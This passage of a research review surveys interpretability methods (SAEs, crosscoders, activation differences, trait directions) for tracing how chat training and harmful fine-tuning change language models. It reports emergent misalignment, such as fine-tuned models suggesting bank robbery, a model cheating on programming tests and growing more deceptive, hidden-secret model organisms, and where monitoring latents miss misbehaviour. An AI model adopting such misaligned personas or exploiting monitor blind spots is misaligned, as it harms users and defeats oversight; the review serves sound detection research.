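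The text used to train the SAE may be responsible for part of the unexplained three quarters. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. The usual score, variance explained, differed only moderately on conversations, at 75% for the Pile SAE and 81% for the conversation SAE. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, where it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to give a better approximation than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

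The two SAEs also learned different latents related to harm. The most important latents in the conversation SAE were active on the template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occurred. Kissane and colleagues interpret it as a broad latent for references to harm. They suggest that web text mentions harm often but seldom contains harmful instructions, so an SAE with a limited number of latents is unlikely to learn one for such instructions.

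They then trained the same two kinds of SAE on the base model. The base model's conversation SAE reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE did, and it had a latent closer to that direction than any in that Pile SAE. The training text mattered more here than which model the SAE was trained on. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs on ordinary pre-training text, so an SAE trained on conversations might have accounted for much more of the direction. However, the comparison used only one very small model and one SAE of each kind, and Qwen base models may have been trained on a good deal of conversation.

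### How the training method changes the direction

If safety training only strengthened a direction that the base model already had, different training methods should produce similar directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods, each applied to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that, unlike DPO, doesn't use a frozen reference model. They computed a difference in means at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts.

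In all three model families, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either did to the reasoning method's. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged again in layers 13–21, and then the cosine between plain fine-tuning and ORPO fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen3, only the plain fine-tuning and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers, and convergence was weakest in Llama.

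Sampling noise explains little of this in Llama and Gemma, where directions computed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 with one another. In the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen3 models, these cosines were only 0.7–0.8, so moderate differences there are weaker evidence of a real change. The training data also complicates the comparison, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a partly different set of prompts.

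The reasoning method may give different results because of where the refusal direction was measured. Researchers usually measure it at the end of the prompt. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so at that point they are about to start reasoning, whereas the other models are about to refuse or comply. If the direction came from that position, it may represent something different in the reasoning models. Measuring it again at the end of the reasoning would show whether the directions then agree.

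Refusal directions can differ in angle and still have the same effect, as persona vectors can. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance differ geometrically, yet steering along any of them makes a model refuse in much the same way, including on harmless prompts. So the low cosines in Llama and the movement that Nguyen and colleagues measured don't by themselves show that training created a new mechanism. The failed forward transfer in Llama Instruct and Gemma is stronger evidence because it was observed in the models' behavior.

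### Recognising harm and deciding to decline

Perhaps base models already recognise harm, and safety training mainly adds the link from recognising it to declining, which would reconcile these results. Other researchers also separate recognition from refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and Wu and colleagues (2026), who divide refusal into recognition and execution. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, distinguishes between how the model computes a refusal signal from the prompt and how it turns that signal into a written refusal.

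This account fits the experiments that only read activations. Base models' activations separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat model's direction, and a base model's SAE can contain a latent close to that direction. The account also fits the small overlap in Gemma 2 2B, if the base model's top latents mostly represent harmful subject matter and the chat model's represent an upcoming refusal. If the link is new, it is not surprising that its direction depends on the training method.

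The steering experiments don't fit well with the idea that the base model's direction represents harm and the chat model has learned to refuse whenever it recognises harm. If so, adding the base direction to the chat model should cause refusals, much as the base model's backtracking vector made a reasoning model backtrack. The Tülu model did refuse, but Llama Instruct and Gemma hardly did. The chat model's direction should also do little in a base model, which would lack the link between harm and refusal, yet it works there.

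Dividing refusal into three steps explains more: recognising harm, deciding to decline, and putting the refusal into words. A base model can recognise harm, and it can write refusals because its training text contains many. Safety training would then mainly change the decision. The chat model's direction, measured just before the answer, would largely represent that decision, which a base model could also put into words. The base model's direction averages over harmful requests that the model only sometimes refuses, so the direction would represent harm strongly and the decision weakly.

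This version needs the further assumption that the chat model decides whether to refuse before the layer where the researchers add the vector. An extra signal of harm would then arrive too late, which would explain why the base direction does so little in Llama Instruct and Gemma. Adding the base direction at earlier layers would test this. If refusals did not increase at any layer, that would also be evidence against the three-step account.

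Some link between harm and refusal also existed before chat training, even in LLaMA 1. The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones. Safety training made that link much more reliable and probably changed how the model computes it. How much the computation had to change may depend on the pre-training data, though only two observations hint at this. Forward transfer worked better in Qwen1.5 than in Llama Instruct or Gemma, and Qwen1.5's base version could already follow the chat template, while Gemma's needed a modified one.

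The usual way of computing the refusal direction cannot settle the question, because in a chat model the harmful prompts are nearly always the refused ones, so the subtraction mixes harm with refusal. Base models answer about half of the harmful requests, which makes it possible to separate the two. Comparing the harmful requests a base model refuses with those it answers would give a direction for the decision to refuse, with harm held roughly constant. Comparing the harmful and harmless requests it answers would give a direction for harm alone. If the three-step account is right, the decision direction should cause refusals in both the base and the chat model, while the harm direction should do so mainly in the chat model, and only at early layers.

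## Features that appear to exist only after chat training

A dictionary trained on the base model has no feature for a direction that post-training created, so the refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B could not show whether any part of the chat model's refusal direction was new. To look for new directions, researchers train one dictionary on both models at once.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

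This kind of dictionary is a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both versions read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations on each token, h_base and h_chat, into one list of latent activations. The activation of latent j is

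f_j = ReLU(e_base,j · h_base + e_chat,j · h_chat + b_j)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has one activation but two directions, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from that model's own directions:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_base,j + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_chat,j + b_chat

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by their relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

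Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (|d_chat,j| − |d_base,j|) / max(|d_chat,j|, |d_base,j|)]

Latents with values between 0 and 0.1 count as base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those between 0.9 and 1.0 as chat-only. So a chat-only latent's base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A shared latent's shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as its longer one.

This measure does not account for angles, so a shared latent can still point in different directions in the two models. In the more reliable of the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. Some of the lower similarity among the rest may be noise.

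### How a shared concept can look new

Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and covered layer 13 of the models' 26, and both learned from a mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. They differ in how they keep most latents inactive. The L1 crosscoder adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum over all latents of

f_j · (|d_base,j| + |d_chat,j|)

The BatchTopK crosscoder has no L1 penalty. It computes the same product for every latent on every token in a batch and keeps only the largest, an average of 100 per token. It had 134 chat-only latents, compared with 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. Both were trained on activations from the same two models, so most of the 3,176 probably appear chat-only because of the penalty.

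Minder and colleagues describe two ways a feature can wrongly appear to exist only after chat training. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Giving the concept a base direction would slightly reduce the reconstruction error but increase the sparsity penalty in proportion to the direction's length. If the added penalty exceeds the reduction in error, training shrinks the direction to zero, and the concept ends up in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

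In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept over different latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models, and an activation of 3 on some token. The penalty for a single shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 3, is also 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstructions are identical too, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK discourages the split because it would use two of the 100 available places instead of one.

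To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, finds the number β that minimises

Σ |β f_j d_chat,j − y|²

over many tokens, where y is a target vector. To test for shrinkage, y is the part of the base activation that the other latents leave unexplained. To test for decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation. They then divide each β by the β for the corresponding target in the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the base target contains almost nothing of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means that the latent is equally present in both models.

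The table shows how many latents each crosscoder assigned only to the later model in a pair, and the share of those latents that Minder and colleagues counted as false because of a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1 latents | False | BatchTopK latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
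| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In Gemma, all but one of the 134 BatchTopK latents pass this check. The last two rows each compare two models that had already been post-trained, and the final row is a rare test of reinforcement learning alone.

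The zeros depend on the cut-off, so they do not prove that these kinds of training add nothing. After medical training, 13 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had scaling ratios below 0.2, although none had a relative decoder norm of 0.9. In the comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2. The figure of 134 is therefore a count at one threshold, not the number of concepts that chat training added.

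### What the surviving latents represent

Many of Gemma's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Some are active when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, leaves out necessary information or requests an answer of a certain length. Several others relate to refusal, including one that is active on requests for harmful instructions and another that is active on stereotypes. The stereotype latent has an activation of 47.9 on a user's statement of dislike for French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb.

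Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each of these two latents while it answered a question about how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model said it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, which needed five times its highest natural activation, the model warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then discussed cheese-making anyway. These are single examples, but they suggest that the latents affect the reason the model gives for refusing. A single refusal direction averaged over many harmful requests would mix these reasons together.

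About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat template's tokens. Some may represent the format of a conversation, which is of little use to a base model. Others may encode how the model will answer, since the template tokens come just before the response.

### How much of the behavioural difference they explain

Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model to measure how the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat model's version of some latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then computed the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's, which is 0 when the two are identical. The baseline is the divergence with an unmodified base activation, and the latents' effect is how much they reduce it.

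Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start of the response. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap on those early tokens, and the lower half closed 6%.

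Neither result isolates the 134 chat-only latents. The 59% comes from the entire dictionary, including more than 62,000 shared latents, and the 50% comes from 1,588 latents. The gap covers only differences already present at layer 13, because the hybrid always uses the chat model's later layers. If training changes how later layers respond to an old direction, as it seems to have done with backtracking, this experiment will not detect the change.

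The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, replacing only the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's closed slightly more of the gap between them than replacing only the reconstruction. On the early tokens, replacing the reconstruction closed far more. The crosscoder therefore describes the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest, and the error could contain other chat-specific features that nobody has identified.

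### New directions or old directions in new contexts

Even a latent that passes the scaling check may not be a new direction, because the check covers only the tokens on which that latent is active. Suppose both models represent danger along the same direction, but chat training makes that direction active on a new kind of request. A crosscoder could use a shared latent for the old contexts and a chat-only latent, pointing the same way, for the new ones. The chat-only latent would pass the check even though the change was feature drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation has shifted.

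In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, as would be expected from drift. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent was that close to any latent with a relative decoder norm below 0.6. The 134 chat-only latents are therefore unlikely to be copies of single old latents, but each could still be a combination of several old directions.

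One could test this by approximating each of the 134 directions with a few latents from a base SAE, as Galichin and colleagues did for the refusal direction. Steering the base model with the same directions would show whether its later layers can already respond to them.

### Crosscoders for smaller changes

BatchTopK avoids the false positives of the L1 penalty, but it also favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the crosscoder's total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. This makes rare changes easy to miss, which matters for model organisms. Researchers train these models to have a known unwanted trait, usually by narrow fine-tuning on many examples of one kind.

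Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training so that small differences count for more. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models and add a loss term for the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = |(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ f_j (d_tuned,j − d_original,j)|²

The sum includes only the reserved latents, so shared latents cannot account for the difference. The training text also includes both models' responses to general prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear in the tuned model's responses.

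Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten model organisms, made from instruction-tuned or similar models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Others showed emergent misalignment, broad misaligned behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples. For each organism, they examined the three reserved latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success when both the effect of steering with a latent and the texts that most activated it matched the trained trait.

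Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that sets aside some latents as shared succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although one passage in the paper lists five for one of the two BatchTopK settings. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the organism's own fine-tuning data where available, but an outside auditor might not have that data. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

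The paper checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found no latents that stood out. This test is too easy, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless text would show whether any training produces latents that look meaningful.

More important for transfer, steering the original model with the main latent from the organism trained on false baking advice made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. A direction that looks specific to the tuned model can therefore still work in the model from before that tuning.

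Kassem and colleagues interpret such effects as evidence of a latent capability in the original model. For the false fact, a simpler explanation is that the original model's later layers can turn a direction about hot ovens into words, even though the model never held the belief. The effect was less specific for the model that liked cats, whose latent made the original model talk about dogs and dolphins as well.

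Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, separate the models more strictly with a dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part for each model, and the latents in one model's part have no direction in the other model. In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than other designs, but it usually also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive.

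The method is designed to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in all three training runs, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two. Most of the latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

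This method cannot measure how much of a model is new, because the designer decides in advance how many latents are exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had difficulties when they tried it on base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, so its value for that comparison is unproven. They add that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation but does not mean the other model lacks the concept.

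### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Averaging activation differences easily reveals narrow fine-tuning that is hard to detect with a standard crosscoder. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 model organisms and their original models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's at a middle layer, then averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Steering the tuned model with them made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

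A language model acting as an investigator then received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms. An investigator without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Crosscoders may miss such a clear signal because the shift is nearly the same on every text. In the reconstruction formulas above, each model has its own constant offset, b_base or b_chat, and these offsets could absorb a constant difference without using any latent. Subtracting the average difference before training the crosscoder would show what other differences remain, if any.

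The trace also remained visible in the difference between the fine-tuned chat model and the original base model, which includes the effects of all the chat training. This test covered five false facts in a Qwen and a Llama model. The trace was weaker than in the usual comparison, but the investigator's scores did not differ significantly.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Its examples are so varied that their effects on the activations probably differ from text to text and largely cancel in the average. This method is therefore good at finding a narrow addition on top of chat training but likely to miss most of what chat training itself changes.

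The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers replaced the tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested. Mixing in just one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, although Llama also learned the false facts less well. Hidden traits may therefore be easier to find in model organisms made without such mixing than in models that have had realistic post-training.

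### How large the new part is

The best estimate for Gemma 2 2B is that 134 of 73,728 latents, or about 0.2%, belong only to the chat model. The Llama models had even fewer. The count may be too low, because BatchTopK is biased toward shared latents and some features are hidden in the reconstruction error, or too high, because some latents may be old directions that appear in new contexts. The estimates also cover only one middle layer in each of three fairly small models. Even several times as many chat-only latents would still be a small part of the dictionary, so most of what the crosscoder finds in the chat model has a counterpart in the base model.

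A small share of the latents, or of the variance, can still determine whether a model behaves safely, because a refusal may depend on very few tokens. Suppose a new latent is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there. If the variance is similar on every token, the latent accounts for only 0.01% of the total. But if that token comes just before the answer, the latent can determine whether the model begins with a refusal, and the rest of the answer continues from there.

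The hybrid experiments suggest that chat behaviour is concentrated at the template tokens and the start of the response. The gap between the effects of the base and chat activations was more than three times as large near the start of the response as over the whole of it. Using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens closed as much of the gap as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific latents at every token, or slightly more. A search for new safety features should therefore focus on the tokens just before and at the start of an answer, using requests that trigger the behaviour.

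## Finding misalignment with dictionaries and directions made before it was trained in

A crosscoder needs activations from both the earlier model and the suspect one, so nobody can train it until the suspect model exists. An SAE or steering direction made from the earlier model is available from the start. If these older tools can find misalignment that later training introduces, developers can keep using them through many rounds of fine-tuning. Finding it this way would also suggest that the harmful training drew on concepts the model already had.

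Emergent misalignment is a convenient test because training on a few thousand narrow examples produces it and ordinary questions reveal it. Most of this research starts from a released chat model, which several of the papers call the "base model" but which is called the "original model" here.

### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

In the largest test, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned separate copies of the chat model GPT-4o, each on 6,000 bad answers about one subject, such as health, law, car maintenance or programming. The resulting models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. One trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. The researchers measured this behavior with 44 prompts and a GPT-4o grader, which counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted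 illegal or unethical acts.

They trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. It has 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training, and cited the Gemma Scope transfer results in support. The SAE had to still work after two more rounds of training, the one that made GPT-4o a chat model and then the harmful fine-tuning.

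Wang and colleagues first ran the original and misaligned models on the 44 prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except those in the system message. They then ranked the latents by how much this average had risen, using nine misaligned models together, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its place in this ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

In the third step, they added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o at 0.4 times the typical activation length. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they looked for the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They also subtracted the directions in the misaligned models and selected the ten latents that influenced misalignment most. They then read the texts on which these ten were most active.

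Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including Second World War airmen laughing about the buildings they had shot at. In chat logs, it was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It responded especially to jailbreaks that give the model a character without limits. Its highest activation on a prompt distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the "toxic persona" latent.

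Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, some only loosely. Different latents also led to different misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors.

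These results cover two of the four senses of transfer, meaning and effect. The evidence on meaning is weaker, because the researchers looked at web text in the base model and at conversations in the chat model. A latent for villainous speech that is also active on requests to play a villain has probably kept its meaning, but using the same text in both models would be a stricter test.

It is less obvious why wrong car advice should activate a latent for villains. Wang and colleagues added the latent's direction to the original model and measured how well the model then predicted each training dataset. Its loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore fit bad advice partly by making this direction more active, which also affects answers on other subjects. The experiment does not show how much the actual training relied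 on this change.

Emergent misalignment also does not depend on undoing safety training. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version after the same fine-tuning. It had a misalignment score of 7% before fine-tuning, mostly from a few narrow problems, but only the incorrect datasets made it broadly misaligned.

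### What the latent detects and what it misses

The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the datasets in the main experiment. Its average activation on a single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart. This result is partly circular, because nine of the misaligned models were used to select the latent. But the models trained on correct advice or on less obvious errors were not used to rank the latents.

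An auditor would usually not know in advance what the misbehaviour was. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets, without the 44 test prompts. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of 100 latents could have found them, but to test which of the 100 mattered, they would still have needed some idea of what behaviour to look for.

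The latent's activation could also rise before the behavioural test showed misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the activation had already increased substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tests but still scored zero for misalignment. However, it became more deceptive in other tests, and latent #10 was more active than in a model trained without cheating.

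Latent #10 does not respond to every kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, some of them good, produced models that were slightly incoherent and occasionally malicious, yet the latent's activation hardly rose. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, which is plausible, but a monitor based on this latent alone would still have missed this behavior.

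### Re-aligning the model

Misalignment from insecure code was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on good examples, four per step. After 35 steps on secure code, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, though unrelated to programming, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

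The latents most relevant to misalignment became less active as the behaviour improved. In the model re-aligned on health advice, however, latent #10 did not return to its original level. That model also wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned on secure code. On a broader set of tests, all forms of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. A score near zero on the main test therefore didn't mean that the second round of training had reversed the first.

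Latent #10 may remain active for at least two reasons. The toxic persona may still influence answers, but too weakly for the main test to detect, or the activity may accompany the habit of writing insecure code, which health advice never corrected. Setting the latent to zero in the re-aligned model would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then wrote insecure code less often, the latent would still be contributing to that behaviour.

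### Replications in open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) partly replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Arditi and Chen induced misalignment with bad medical advice and found latents for evil characters, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and cruelty. One Llama latent was active on prompts that tell a model to become an evil character with no safeguards. Adding this latent's direction made the model propose a nuclear meltdown when it was offered one wish.

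Their dictionaries are less useful as evidence of transfer from a base model because Arditi and Chen trained them on the instruct models. About 30% of the training data was chat, and 0.5% was text of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. The SAEs existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but they may have learned some of their latents from examples of the behaviour they later helped to find. Training two SAEs that differ only in whether their data includes those examples would show how much the examples mattered.

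Arditi and Chen also found latents differently. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the misaligned model's, at the last token before the answer, and compared the result with every latent's direction. In Llama, the ten latents they highlighted had cosines of 0.08 to 0.13 with this difference. If the ten directions are roughly perpendicular, together they account for only about 11% of the difference's squared length. The best match among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07, so the weaker matches mean little without the steering results.

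In Llama, the ten latents also rose considerably in a model trained on good medical advice, though less than in the misaligned one. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general or from the medical subject matter. An auditor who compared only the misaligned model with the original would attribute the whole increase to misalignment.

Arditi and Chen's most useful addition was to set the ten latents to zero at one layer of each misaligned model. This ablation significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the answers stayed coherent. Subtracting a direction, as Wang and colleagues did, can push a model far past the point where the latent is inactive. Ablation only removes existing activity, so it is better evidence that the misaligned models use these latents. Some misalignment remained, and other latents, other layers or directions missing from the dictionary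 must account for it.

### Latents that cause misalignment but do not sustain it

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to four models. They reused the Llama and Qwen dictionaries from Arditi and Chen, and used Google's existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. To remove the effects of subject matter, they compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security). They measured misalignment by collecting 240 answers to eight open-ended questions and taking the share that a grader judged both misaligned and coherent.

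They read descriptions of the latents that had changed most and chose about 30 candidates per model. When they added each candidate's direction to an aligned model, one in five induced misalignment. The table compares the strongest latent in each model with the worst of the three fine-tuned versions. It uses the fine-tuning figures from the paper's detailed results, which are higher for Llama and Qwen than those in a summary elsewhere in the paper.

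| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers with steering | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from the 200 whose activity had risen most after the model became misaligned. In the three models for which they give results, these latents induced misalignment in 0.06–0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen latents. A rise in activity was therefore not enough to make a latent cause misalignment. Among the chosen latents, the size of the rise did not predict how much misalignment they caused.

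They then tried to remove misalignment by subtracting the latents that induced it. In Gemma 2, subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the misalignment rate to about 1% in all three fields. But subtracting the strongest inducing latents in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not re-align the models across fields. Evidently, a direction can cause a behaviour in one model without sustaining it in another. Wang and colleagues had found a hint of this in GPT-4o, where steering with any single latent produced a different mixture of misbehaviours than fine-tuning did.

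Suppressing misalignment by steering doesn't show what caused it. Vetter and colleagues also added latents that had become less active during the harmful training. In the Gemma 2 medical model, adding a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. The politeness may have overridden whatever was causing the bad answers. Subtracting a villain latent could also override the cause, which is another reason to prefer ablation.

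### What kind of text the latents come from

Vetter and colleagues looked for text that might have taught the models these concepts. The models' pre-training data is not public, so the researchers ranked one million documents from an open collection by average activation for 23 latents that induce misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blogs full of mockery. Some latents responded more to tone than to subject, so a filter that removes harmful topics could miss much of the relevant text.

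Fine-tuning on the human-written documents, with an artificial user prompt added to each, did not reliably induce misalignment. The models gave few misaligned answers and often became incoherent. When Gemma 3 was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned, while less than 10% were incoherent. At the same learning rate, questions and answers based on random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers.

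Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pre-training to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. This is close to the persona selection model, and it would explain why examples in the form of an assistant's answers work better than stories about villains. But the synthetic examples differ from the documents in authorship as well as format, because a language model wrote them. Testing human-written answers in the same format would separate the two. The experiment also cannot show that such documents created the latents during pre-training, which would require training models with and without those documents.

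### Following trait directions during fine-tuning

A developer can choose a few directions before training and monitor them as it proceeds, instead of searching a dictionary afterwards. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues did this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), using four instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction for each trait, they told the original model to show the trait or its opposite, and took the difference between the mean activations just before the answer.

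During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations. If h̄(k) is this average at step k and d is a trait direction of length 1, the change along that trait is

Δs(k) = h̄(k) · d − h̄(0) · d

This gives seven numbers for each checkpoint. For each language model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers. They trained it on runs with four datasets and tested it on runs with three other datasets. It raised an alarm when the predicted rate was above 6%.

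Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 counted as dangerous because they exceeded 6% in the behavioural test. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent, but the comparison with other directions is convincing. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. A single persona vector for evil missed only 3.7% but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe checkpoints.

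An SAE did much worse, missing at least 31.8%. However, it had only 256 latents, and Nghiem and colleagues trained it from scratch for this purpose. The result is weak evidence about how a dictionary with millions of latents, like the one for GPT-4o, would do.

Most of the movement was along one combination of the seven traits, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on mathematics moved the model in nearly the same direction, but not as far. Distance alone was not a reliable sign of misalignment either, because two Llama runs that had moved equally far along this combination gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers. Telling them apart required the numbers for all seven traits.

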